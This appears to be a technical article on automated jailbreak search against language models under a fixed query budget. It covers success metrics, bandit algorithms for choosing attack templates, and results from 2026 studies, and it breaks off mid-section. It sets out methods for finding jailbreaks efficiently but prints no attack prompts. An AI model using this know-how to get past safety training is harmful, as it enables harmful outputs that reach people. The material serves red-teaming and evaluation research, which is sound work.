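# Automated search for jailbreak prompts under a fixed query budget

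## What is searched, what counts as success and what a budget counts

Automated jailbreak search tests whether a language model's refusals hold. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A program tries such changes one after another until it finds one that works or reaches a limit on the number of tries. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers run these searches. Each try takes time and costs money, and a tester with more candidate prompts than tries has to choose which to try next.

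Models refuse harmful requests because developers train them to. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers fine-tune the model on preferences between answers and add safety datasets, so that it tends to recognise harmful requests and decline them. Many developers also add filters that check the incoming prompt or the outgoing answer. A tester who gets past the training but not the filters still gets no harmful answer, so the target model in a test is the model together with any filters around it.

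A model trained this way tends to refuse harmful requests, but it can still comply when the same request is put in another form, for instance translated or placed inside a piece of fiction. Many of these forms are reusable. A template is a wrapper into which a tester can insert any harmful request, and an attack library is a fixed set of known templates or attack methods.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies still relied on manual red teaming, in which people attack their own system by hand to find its faults, and that it could not cover the range of prompts a model might receive. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes how testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, turned to automation. They asked a chatbot a dangerous question in various ways, and it refused to answer. They then ran an algorithm that sent the chatbot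 thousands of automated prompts.

Trying every known jailbreak takes many queries, even when the process is automated. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that trying about 100 known jailbreaks on 1,000 requests takes some 100,000 calls to the target. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of how to order a library of 30 attacks, notes that an attack may succeed against one model and defence and fail against another. A tester would therefore have to repeat the whole run for every combination of model and defence.

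### The search loop

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM is the target model, G is a harmful goal and JUDGE determines whether the response counts as harmful. The goal is usually a single harmful request from a benchmark, called a behaviour. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a person.

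A search turns this definition into a loop.

1. Choose an attack, either from the library or by having another language model (the attacker model) write a new prompt.
2. Apply it to the behaviour and send the result to the target.
3. Pass the response to the judge, whose verdict becomes the reward, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. Update the record of what has worked, and choose again.

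On each turn, the search tries one of 30 or 100 attacks, and the tester sees a reward only for that attack. Shukla and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a rule repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's payoff.

Searches differ in how soon the result of an attempt affects later ones. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model reads the target's response after each failure and rewrites the prompt for the same behaviour. The schedulers in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* fix the order of attacks before they start on a behaviour, so the results change the order only for later behaviours.

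Shukla and colleagues give the judge in step 3 the original request and the response, but withhold the altered prompt, because the alteration may hide the harmful intent from the judge as well as from the target. The judge's verdicts both guide the search and determine the success rate that the tester finally reports. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends using separate judges for these two purposes where possible, because a search that learns from a judge's verdicts will also learn to exploit its mistakes.

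### Two problems with one name

Researchers use this loop for two different ends, and a good method for one can be a poor method for the other.

Sometimes the tester wants a template that works across many behaviours, which is the problem Shukla and colleagues set up. Their search goes through a long series of requests, picking a jailbreak for each and observing the reward before moving on. It produces a set of weights over the jailbreaks, which an attacker can apply to new requests with or without further updating. The search doesn't retry a behaviour after a failed attempt, but the failure improves its choice of jailbreak for later behaviours.

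At other times the tester holds one behaviour fixed and wants any attack that works on it within K tries. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* states its objective this way: maximise the probability that at least one of the first K attacks succeeds. The search stops at the first success. A failure costs one attempt and nothing else, and it makes no difference whether the attack that finally works would ever work again. (The two problems can meet in a single system. The online schedulers in that study pursue any success on the current behaviour, but they rank the attacks partly by how each did on earlier ones.)

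The difference matters in practice to people who test deployed systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's red teaming, Davies distinguishes "universal" jailbreaks, which a user can rely on through a long harmful project with many exchanges, from a single occasion on which a model produced something toxic. Being universal in this sense is a stricter standard than being the best template in a library, which may still fail on half the behaviours.

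### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the standard measure, and it has at least two meanings. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. The per-behaviour rate is the share of behaviours on which at least one attempt succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate per test case, where a test case is one prompt written to elicit a given behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues count a behaviour as a success if any response to it passes the judge. The two rates are equal when a search makes exactly one attempt on each behaviour, as in the formula that Shukla and colleagues use, and this probably helps the ambiguity persist.

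Success@K makes the number of attempts explicit. With n behaviours, and with r(i,k) for the reward of the k-th attempt on behaviour i,

Success@K = (1/n) × Σᵢ max[ r(i,1), …, r(i,K) ].

The maximum is 1 if any of the K attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity ASR@B, where B is the number of calls to the target.

An invented example shows how far the figures can diverge. A tester tries each of three templates once on each of five behaviours.

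| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 | Behaviour 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Template B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Template C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Any template | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

Six of the fifteen attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 40%. The ASR per behaviour and Success@3 are both 80%, and the best single template scores 60%. All of these figures are correct for the same fifteen responses.

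For smaller K, the order matters. Success@1 is 60% if A goes first and 20% if C does. If the tester tries A and then B, Success@2 stays at 60%, because B works only where A has already worked. Trying C second raises it to 80%, even though C has the worst record of the three templates. A tester looking for a reusable template should choose A, while one who wants any success should try A and then C.

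Stopping early also changes the ASR per attempt. If the tester uses the order A, C, B and stops testing each behaviour after its first success, the search makes eight attempts instead of fifteen. Four of them succeed, so the ASR per attempt rises from 40% to 50% although the templates are no better. The average number of attempts per behaviour is 1.6. With the order A, B, C it would be 1.8, for the same Success@3. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* reports this average as well as Success@K, counting the full K attempts for every behaviour on which the search failed. The average is useful because Success@K is the same whether a search succeeds on its first attempt or its last.

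Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to the term "attack success rate". They point out that most papers use it for the share of goals met, which an author can raise by allowing more attempts per goal. They liken comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A significance test can't fix the comparison, because the two rates estimate different things.

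### What a budget counts

The most common budget is the query budget, the number of calls to the target model. He and colleagues count each response as one call, even when a single batched request returns several. They argue for this unit because every attack without access to the model's internals must query the target, anyone can count the queries, and queries are in practice the scarce resource, since companies limit the rate of requests and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones.

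Even this count can be ambiguous. A budget of 1,000 calls can mean one attempt on each of 1,000 behaviours, which suits a search for a reusable template, or ten attempts on each of 100. With early stopping, ten attempts is the maximum, and the search may use far fewer. The number of responses generated can also differ from the number that enter the final score. In Nguyen and colleagues' set-up, one rewriting attack draws up to 25 responses from the target for each behaviour, but only the last revision from each of five parallel searches is eligible for the final selection. The same attack also calls the target model to rewrite prompts and check for refusals, and those calls are not attempts.

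A search also uses compute outside the target model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) break down the compute used in one step, using the approximation that running a model takes about 2 × N × L arithmetic operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the number of tokens it processes.

- A template attack pays for the target's response and for the judge.
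- PAIR pays for both and also for the attacker model that rewrites the prompt.
- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which needs access to the model's weights, pays for a gradient calculation and for 128 trial runs of candidate suffixes, and only then for a response and a verdict.

Ten steps of GCG therefore involve 1,280 candidate evaluations that are not included in a count of ten queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran all three kinds of attack on the same 200 behaviours with the same limit of ten queries. A run of the template attack or PAIR took about 0.5 to 1 hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), and a run of GCG took about 3 to 10 hours, depending on model size.

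A query budget omits judge calls, which may use a significant amount of compute. In those experiments, the target's responses averaged roughly 180 to 320 tokens, while the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. If the judge and target are the same size, then by the approximation above, each verdict takes several times as much compute as the response it judges.

Choosing an attack can also use tokens. One scheduler in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* asks a language model to rank the library for each behaviour, and the study reports the tokens used for ranking separately from those used for attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces published attacks using the original papers' settings, reports mean tokens per query alongside ASR as a rough proxy for cost. Time is the natural unit for human red teams. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest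 picture yet* measures a model's resistance by how long the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak.

Ehghaghi et al. propose measuring all computation by the total number of arithmetic operations, which does not depend on the hardware and can be converted into energy or money. He et al. reply that outsiders generally cannot know this number for a closed model, and that different resources are not interchangeable. Rewriting prompts on the tester's own machine, for example, does not risk getting an account suspended, as calls to the target do. Each position seems right for a different kind of tester. A developer testing its own model has the weights and pays mainly for computation, while an outsider testing a released product may run out of calls long before running out of computing power. A claim that two methods had equal budgets is therefore hard to interpret unless the unit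 is stated, and the safest practice is to report target calls alongside the other resources used.

### The benchmarks

Three sets of behaviours recur in experiments on jailbreak search. AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests published by Zou and colleagues in 2023. Researchers often use a subset of 50, in some studies expressly to remove near-duplicates. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 include images, and studies of text attacks often use only the 200 "standard" ones. JailbreakBench contains 100 behaviours in ten categories, and 100 harmless requests on the same topics for testing whether a model refuses too much.

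The sets overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. If a search is tuned on one set and tested on another, the test may include requests already used in tuning, unless the experimenters remove them.

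## What bandit theory predicts for a fixed budget

Suppose a tester has 30 templates and 1,000 calls to the target. An equal split gives each template about 33 calls, many of which go to poor templates. A rule that adapts during the run could shift calls to the better templates, but it has to use some calls on every template to find out which are better. Bandit theory is the mathematics of this trade-off. It estimates how many calls the learning takes and how much the tester can gain from it, both of which depend mainly on how far apart the templates' success rates are.

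### The problem and its two goals

The name "bandit" comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms (Lai and Robbins, *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, 1985). Each of the K arms pays a random reward, and the mean reward μᵢ of arm i is unknown. Here each arm is a template, and the reward is 1 if the template works on a given try and 0 if it doesn't. If the tester draws a new behaviour at random for each try, μᵢ is the share of behaviours on which template i works. Let μ* be the best arm's mean and Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ be arm i's gap.

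One goal is to collect as much reward as possible during the run. Regret measures the shortfall against always picking the best arm:

Regret after n tries = nμ* − (expected total reward) = Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Tᵢ(n)],

where Tᵢ(n) is the number of times the rule picks arm i. Each pick of a 5% template when a 40% template is available adds 0.35 to the regret.

Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to log n for any rule that does reasonably well whatever the arms' true rates are. Such a rule can never quite stop checking the arms that look poor, because a good arm may have had bad luck early on. The bound requires about ln n / I tries on each losing arm, where for rewards of 0 and 1

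I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

with p the losing arm's rate and q the best arm's. For 5% against 40%, I is 0.33, and a run of 1,000 tries should include about 21 on each losing arm. For 20% against 24%, I is only 0.0046, and the formula gives about 1,500 tries per losing arm, which is more than the whole run. (The bound holds in the limit of long runs, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.)

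The other goal is best-arm identification. After n tries the tester names one arm, and only that arm's success rate matters. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient given the wrong treatment suffers. A cosmetics company testing its products cares only about the one it finally sells. A developer looking for the template that most threatens its model is in the same position as the cosmetics company. Shukla and colleagues note that an attacker who stops updating the weights over jailbreaks before turning to new requests has a problem close to best-arm identification, while one who keeps updating them wants low regret.

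A rule that keeps regret low can be poor at identifying the best arm. In a run of n tries, a rule with logarithmic regret tries each losing arm only about log n times. Doubling the run from 1,000 to 2,000 tries raises ln n by 10%, so a larger budget hardly improves the rule's estimates of the losing arms. Audibert and colleagues cite an earlier result that under such rules, the expected shortfall of the arm finally picked, compared with the best arm, shrinks no faster than a power of n. Under rules designed for identification, it shrinks exponentially.

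### Four rules for choosing the next arm

**Epsilon-greedy** picks the arm with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε, and a random arm with probability ε. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out that a constant ε makes regret grow linearly, because the random picks never stop. Shrinking ε in proportion to 1/n makes the growth logarithmic, but the tester must then know a lower bound on the gap between the best two arms. In their experiments, no single setting worked well on every problem, and performance dropped quickly when the setting was wrong. Linear growth may be tolerable on a short run. With ε = 0.1, one template at 40% and 29 at 5%, the random picks lose about 34 successes per 1,000 tries.

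**UCB1** (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the largest value of

average reward of arm i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of tries so far and nᵢ the number on arm i. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the rule tries the arm and grows slowly while the arm waits.

Since UCB1 involves no chance of its own, it is easy to follow by hand. Suppose that template A succeeds on its first try and that B and C fail. The run might then continue like this, with ties going to the earlier letter:

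| Tries so far | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Next pick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | A | failure |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.67 | A | failure |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.79 | 1.79 | B | success |
| 6 | 1.43 | 1.84 | 1.89 | C | |

After six tries, the rule picks C, which has never worked, over B, which has worked once in two tries. At this stage every bonus is greater than 1, the highest possible average reward, so the bonuses largely determine the choice.

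With 30 templates this phase lasts a long time. If one template again succeeds on 40% of tries and the other 29 on 5%, the indices are roughly equal after 1,000 tries when the good template has had about 130 tries and each of the others about 30. That gives about 95 successes, compared with 62 for uniform choice and 400 for always using the best template. Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1 spends at most about 8 ln n / Δ² tries on each inferior arm, but here that is 451 tries on each of 29 templates, far more than the 1,000 available, so the bound is uninformative. They also tried a bonus scaled to each arm's observed variance, which did much better in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. Those experiments ran for 100,000 plays on two or ten arms, or at least 10,000 plays per arm on average. By comparison, the training set of Shukla and colleagues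 has 9,036 requests for 70 jailbreaks, or about 129 tries per jailbreak at one try per request.

**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate. When rewards are 0 or 1, the usual choice is the Beta distribution. Its parameters α and β act as counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α + β). At each step, Thompson sampling draws one random value from each arm's distribution and tries the arm with the highest value. A success adds 1 to that arm's α, and a failure adds 1 to its β. An arm with few tries has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high value and gets another try.

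The starting counts can incorporate results from earlier tests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* sets α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1, where p is the attack's past success rate. An attack with a past rate of 40% starts at Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 43%, and one with a past rate of 5% starts at Beta(1.25, 5.75), with a mean of 18%. The prior has the same weight as seven tries. Ten straight failures move the stronger attack to Beta(3, 14) and lower its mean to 18%, so an outdated prior soon loses influence once the rule starts trying the attack. For each behaviour, the study draws one value from each attack's distribution and tries the attacks in descending order of those values.

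**EXP3** is for rewards that do not come from fixed success rates. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, make no statistical assumptions about how the rewards arise. In its standard form the rule gives every arm a weight wᵢ, initially 1, and picks arm i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) × wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ + γ/K,

where γ sets the amount of random exploration. After a reward r it multiplies the chosen arm's weight by exp[γr / (K pᵢ)]. The division by pᵢ makes a success count for more on an arm that the rule seldom picks, which compensates for the smaller number of observations. With 30 arms and γ = 0.1, the first success raises an arm's weight from 1 to 1.105 and its probability from 3.33% to 3.64%. A failure changes nothing.

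The weaker assumptions make learning slower, and whether they are worth it depends on the test. If a benchmark lists its behaviours by category, a template's success rate may change abruptly from one category to the next, making UCB1's running averages misleading. Putting the behaviours in random order removes that problem without using extra queries. A provider that updates its filters during a test creates a similar problem, which shuffling does not remove. However, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer note that their regret bounds for UCB1 and epsilon-greedy still hold when the arms' rewards depend on one another, as they will if several templates tend to work on the same behaviours.

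### How many tries it takes to separate two templates

The gap between two arms enters these results as a square, and a standard sample-size calculation shows why. Give each of two templates m tries, and let their true success rates be p₁ and p₂, with Δ the difference. The difference between the observed rates has a standard error of

SE = √{ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / m }.

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 SE. For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 SE beyond that threshold. Setting Δ = 2.80 SE and solving for m gives

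m = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ².

The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of tries, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many tries to detect.

| | 40% against 5% | 24% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Sum of the two variances | 0.2875 | 0.3424 |
| Tries per template | 19 | 1,680 |
| Tries for 30 templates | 570 | 50,400 |

A budget of 1,000 calls is enough for the first comparison across the whole library, but the second comparison needs more than 1,000 calls for each of the two templates.

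Both figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula treats the observed rates as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when a template with a 5% success rate has 19 tries and probably one success. It also compares only two templates, whereas a tester choosing among 30 must compare the best one with 29 others. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% across all 29 comparisons requires a stricter threshold, which roughly doubles the tries needed per template.

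### Naming the best of many templates

Audibert and colleagues show that with two arms, an equal split of tries is the best way to identify the better one. With more arms, a rule can save tries by dropping clearly worse arms early. They also find that a good adaptive rule needs on the order of the sum of 1/Δᵢ² tries, up to a logarithmic factor, where the sum is over all arms except the best and Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. An equal split among K arms needs on the order of K/Δ² tries, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms, because it gives every arm as many tries as the second-best arm requires.

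How much a tester saves therefore depends on how uneven the gaps are. Suppose one template succeeds 40% of the time, one 35% and the other 28 only 5%. The sum is about 1,030 if both leading templates are counted at the small gap of 0.05, as Audibert and colleagues do, while K/Δ² for the equal split is 12,000. The theory leaves out constant factors, so neither figure is an actual number of tries, but the ratio suggests a large saving. If the other 29 templates instead all trail the best by the same amount, as in both columns of the table above, the two expressions are nearly equal, and an adaptive rule can identify the best template only modestly faster than an equal split, however large the gap is.

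Sequential halving is a simple rule of this adaptive kind, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013). It divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds, rounded up. In each round it gives all remaining arms the same number of tries and then discards the worse half. Nothing needs tuning. For 30 templates and 1,000 tries the schedule is:

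| Round | Templates left | Tries per template | Tries in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 195 |
| 3 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The two finalists get 194 tries each, almost six times what an equal split would give them. The main risk is in the first round, when templates are kept or dropped after only six tries each. A template with a 40% success rate, competing against 29 with a 5% rate, has just under a 5% chance of failing all six tries. Even then it may survive a random tie-break, so the chance of losing it in that round is about 3%. A template with a 24% success rate, competing against 29 with a 20% rate, survives the first round about 59% of the time, which is little better than chance, and it must then get through four more rounds.

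The successive rejects rule of Audibert and colleagues discards one template at a time. On the same budget, it tries every template at least 10 times and the last two 139 times each, so its early rejections are based on more tries and its final choice on fewer.

Both rules need to know the budget in advance. If a tester doesn't know it, they can run sequential halving with a small budget, double the budget, and run it again. The analysis in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) shows that this takes at most twice the budget that would have sufficed. A tester can also send prompts to the target in parallel batches instead of one at a time. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives an example with 32 arms in which 20 batches of 5,000 pulls lead to the same choice as 100,000 pulls in sequence.

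The success rates from an adaptive search are biased estimates of the templates' true rates. A template, or arm, that is unlucky early on gets no more tries, so its average stays low, while a lucky arm gets more tries, which pull its average back towards the truth. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under sequential halving each arm's average is too low in expectation. A tester who publishes the winning template's success rate should first measure it again on fresh behaviours.

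### The most that learning can gain

How much could any of these rules add to the number of successes? A rule that picks templates without regard to the behaviour can earn at most μ* per try, and uniform choice earns the average rate of all the templates. The gain over uniform choice therefore cannot exceed

best arm's rate − average rate of all arms.

With one template at 40% and 29 at 5%, the average success rate is 6.2%, so a tester can gain at most 33.8 percentage points over uniform choice, or 338 extra successes in 1,000 tries. A tester who tries each template 19 times and then uses the apparent winner for the other 430 tries can expect about 35 successes in the first stage and 172 in the second, if that template is the best one. The total is 207, compared with 62 under uniform choice and 95 or so under UCB1. This method beats UCB1 only because the tester knew roughly how large the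 gap was and could stop exploring at the right time.

If one template succeeds 24% of the time and the rest succeed 20% of the time, a search can beat uniform choice by at most 3.9 percentage points. A tester who knew the best template in advance would get 240 successes from 1,000 tries instead of 201, but finding that template takes about 50,000 tries by the calculation above. When success rates are this close, learning is slow and gains little over uniform choice. Settling on the wrong template also lowers the success rate by only four points compared with the best one.

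A selection rule has equally little to gain when every template's success rate is near 0 or near 1. If all the rates lie between 0% and 3%, no rule can gain more than 3 points, and if they all lie above 95%, no rule can gain more than 5. A gap of a given size is easier to detect at these extremes because the rewards vary less. Separating 3% from 1% takes about 770 tries per template, compared with 9,800 for 51% and 49%. Even at 770 tries per template, a library of 30 needs more than 20,000 tries.

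Low success rates also make learning difficult, because a rule has no successes to learn from until a template works. If all 30 templates succeed 1% of the time, a run of 100 tries has a 37% chance of producing no successes. During such a run, UCB1 cycles through the templates, EXP3 keeps choosing uniformly, and Thompson sampling with equal priors favors the templates with the fewest failures.

A small ceiling can still matter to a tester who needs only one success. Suppose the best template works 3% of the time and the average is 0.5%. The ceiling is the difference, 2.5 percentage points, yet the expected wait for the first success is about 33 tries with the best template and 200 with an average one. The tester can hardly learn which template is best during the current run, because the first success ends the search, so the tester would need a prior from earlier tests.

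### Flat and smooth landscapes

Some authors call a flat reward landscape "too smooth". In mathematics smoothness means something else, and it helps a search. A landscape is smooth in the Lipschitz sense if similar arms earn similar rewards:

|μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where d measures how different two arms are and L is a constant. A flat landscape satisfies this with L close to zero. A landscape that runs from 0% at one end to 90% at the other can satisfy it as well, and there the condition is valuable, because each result also carries information about the arm's neighbours.

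Suppose thousands of prompts differ only in how heavily they disguise the request, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that L is 1, so the success rates of two prompts differ by at most the distance between them on that scale. Ten evenly spaced prompts put every other prompt within 0.05 of a tested one. Ignoring noise, the best of the ten then has a success rate within 5 percentage points of the best prompt overall, however many prompts there are. If neighbouring prompts had unrelated success rates, the tester would have to try every one.

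The same idea helps with a small library. Suppose 30 templates fall into five families of six, and templates in a family succeed at about the same rate. A budget of 1,000 tries, split evenly, allows 200 per family but only 33 per template. Telling a 35% family from a 20% one takes about 136 tries each, so the budget is large enough to compare families but not individual templates. The four rules above treat the arms as unrelated, so the tester has to supply the families or the distance.

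Contextual bandits generalise across behaviours. Shukla and colleagues test rules of this type, including LinUCB, which predicts each arm's reward as a weighted sum of features of the request and adds a bonus for uncertainty, much as UCB1 does. The features come from a sentence embedding model, which turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. A template that works on one request about fraud then gets a higher predicted reward on the next fraud request.

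A contextual rule can also exceed the ceiling described in the last section, because it can choose a different template for each behaviour. In the earlier example with five behaviours, the best single template succeeded on 60%, but a rule that always picked the right template would reach 80% with one try per behaviour. However, a contextual rule has more to learn. If the embedding has 400 numbers and there are 30 templates, LinUCB fits 12,000 weights, while UCB1 keeps only 30 averages.

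One scheduler in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* adapts to the behaviour by turning the language model's ranking into points, 30 for the top attack and 1 for the last, and adding

ln[(1 + successes) / (1 + failures)]

from the attack's record on earlier behaviours. An attack that has failed nine times out of nine loses 2.3 points, or two to three places in the order. It would take about 150 straight failures to cost it five. Feedback in this scheduler can therefore settle close calls in the ranking but is slow to overturn a bad one.

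### Why Success@K rewards variety

Regret and best-arm identification are both based on each arm's own success rate, but Success@K depends on how many behaviours a set of templates covers together, as template C showed in the earlier example. Two templates that each succeed on the same 40% of behaviours cover only 40% together. If their successes were independent, they would cover 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. A 40% template and a 25% template that succeed on different behaviours cover 65%. A template with a success rate 15 points lower can therefore add more coverage if it overlaps less with the others.

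A template's value as a second try depends on its success rate on the behaviours where the first template failed. Suppose that, out of 100 behaviours, template A breaks 40, B breaks the same 40, and C breaks 25 others. After A, B breaks none of the remaining 60, while C breaks 25 of them, or 42%. One way to order the templates is to add, at each step, the one that breaks the most behaviours still unbroken. By a standard result on coverage problems, the resulting set always breaks at least 63% as many behaviours as the best set of the same size. This method needs each template's result on each behaviour, which a table of average success rates does not contain.

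A search that stops at the first success collects some of this information as a by-product. If B always comes after A, the search tries B only on behaviours that A failed to break, so B accumulates failures. Thompson sampling with Beta counts will then move B down the order, even though B alone is as good as A. The records also become hard to interpret for any other purpose. In this example, if B and C each always came straight after A, B would show a success rate of 0% instead of 40%, and C would show 42% instead of 25%.

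Within a single behaviour, a bandit rule gets very little information, because every result before the last is a failure. Those failures show only which attacks not to repeat and, if the rule includes information about how attacks are related, which relatives of a failed attack to put off. When the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as in the experiments of Shukla and colleagues, trying the same template again on the same behaviour wastes a call. When the answers vary at random, a second try may succeed, which makes repeated sampling a separate way to use the budget. A low-regret rule should concentrate its tries on one winning attack over many behaviours, but this is a poor way to use K tries on a single behaviour.

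Testers can also build in variety directly. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* instructs the language model that ranks attacks to put different families near the top, so that a few tries cover several mechanisms. The choice of bandit rule also affects variety. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treated ten attack styles as arms and compared epsilon-greedy with UCB. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy took 71% of its prompts from one style, while UCB took no more than 35% from any. With one try, epsilon-greedy had the higher success rate on five of six target models. With ten tries, UCB was ahead on three, level on two and behind on one. This is the direction the coverage argument predicts, although several of the ten-try scores were too close to 100% to show much difference.

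## Experiments on fixed libraries of known attacks

Bandit theory puts a bound on what a selection rule can gain from a given set of success rates, but researchers have to measure those rates on real models. The cleanest way to compare rules is to fix the library of attacks beforehand and run every rule on it, against the same targets and behaviours. Every rule then has the same attacks available, so apart from chance, any difference in results comes from the order in which the rules try them.

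Two studies from 2026 use this design. Shukla and colleagues look for a jailbreak that works across many requests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* covers a tester who has five attempts at each behaviour and wants at least one to succeed.

### Seventy jailbreaks on fifteen models

Shukla and colleagues collected 70 known jailbreaks, including role-play scripts, encodings and demands about the form of the answer. One of the 70 is the request with nothing added. They targeted 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters.

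The requests come from FrankensteinBench, a benchmark of 11,279 harmful requests that the team assembled from seven older benchmarks and extended with requests written by language models. It covers finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and harm to the public. Each request is labeled "simple" or "complex" according to how much technical expertise it takes to write. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with an average of 50% of the complex test requests and 39% of the simple ones. Some of that compliance may be harmless. When annotators rated a sample of 120 requests, 15% of their ratings were "not harmful", mostly on requests beyond their expertise.

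The team generated and judged a response to every combination of jailbreak, request and model, almost 12 million in all. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gets the same response. They can therefore test a selection rule by looking up its choices one after another in a complete table of outcomes. Filling the table takes an estimated 107,000 GPU-hours, but each test run then takes less than 30 seconds. The researchers can also use the table to compare each rule with the best single jailbreak, which a real tester would not know.

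Each rule began with an exploration phase, in which it picked one jailbreak for each of 9,036 requests and learned from the verdicts. In the main experiment, it then stopped learning and picked a jailbreak for each of 1,239 test requests, which the team had checked by hand. On these requests, Thompson sampling achieved a "37% gain" over uniform choice, and EXP3 a gain of about 27%.

The gains are almost certainly in percentage points. The same authors describe the difference between 50% and 39% as 11%. A second experiment points the same way. Here the rules explored on five of the six domains and then faced test requests from the sixth, and the averages stayed within about 6 points of the main results:

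| Rule | Verdicts seen per request | Uses the text of the request | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weighted majority | 70 | no | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | no | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | 1 | no | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | 1 | yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | 1 | yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | 1 | yes | 47.2% |

If the gains over uniform choice are 37 percentage points for Thompson sampling and 27 for EXP3, the two methods' averages put uniform choice at 47.6% and 46.0%, which agree well. If the gains are relative, the same averages put it at 61.8% and 57.5%, which are further apart.

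Uniform choice is a weak baseline because it succeeds about 47% of the time, while the plain request already succeeds 44% of the time. Many of the 70 jailbreaks do worse than the plain request, and the weakest, an encoding, averages only 5%. One template averages 73% across the 15 models, so using it on every model would achieve about 26 points of the bandit algorithm's 37-point gain over uniform choice without any learning. The remaining 11 or so points come from adapting to each model. This split is approximate because it combines figures from two experiments, but it suggests that a published table of results would help an attacker more than the bandit algorithm would.

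Thompson sampling loses little by receiving only one verdict per request, as the first row of the table shows. Randomised weighted majority works much like EXP3 but uses the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every request. It therefore needs 70 times as many calls, yet it finishes less than 2 points ahead of Thompson sampling.

EXP3 is further behind, partly because it never stops exploring. At its standard setting for 70 arms and 9,036 rounds, it picks at random about 14% of the time, even after learning has ended. Random picks succeed about 47% of the time and the best jailbreaks about 86%, so this alone lowers its success rate by roughly 5 percentage points.

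### Which "best jailbreak" the bandits beat

Shukla and colleagues write that their bandits outperform the best jailbreaks. Their most striking example is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time on this model, compared with 6% for the template that did best on average across all models.

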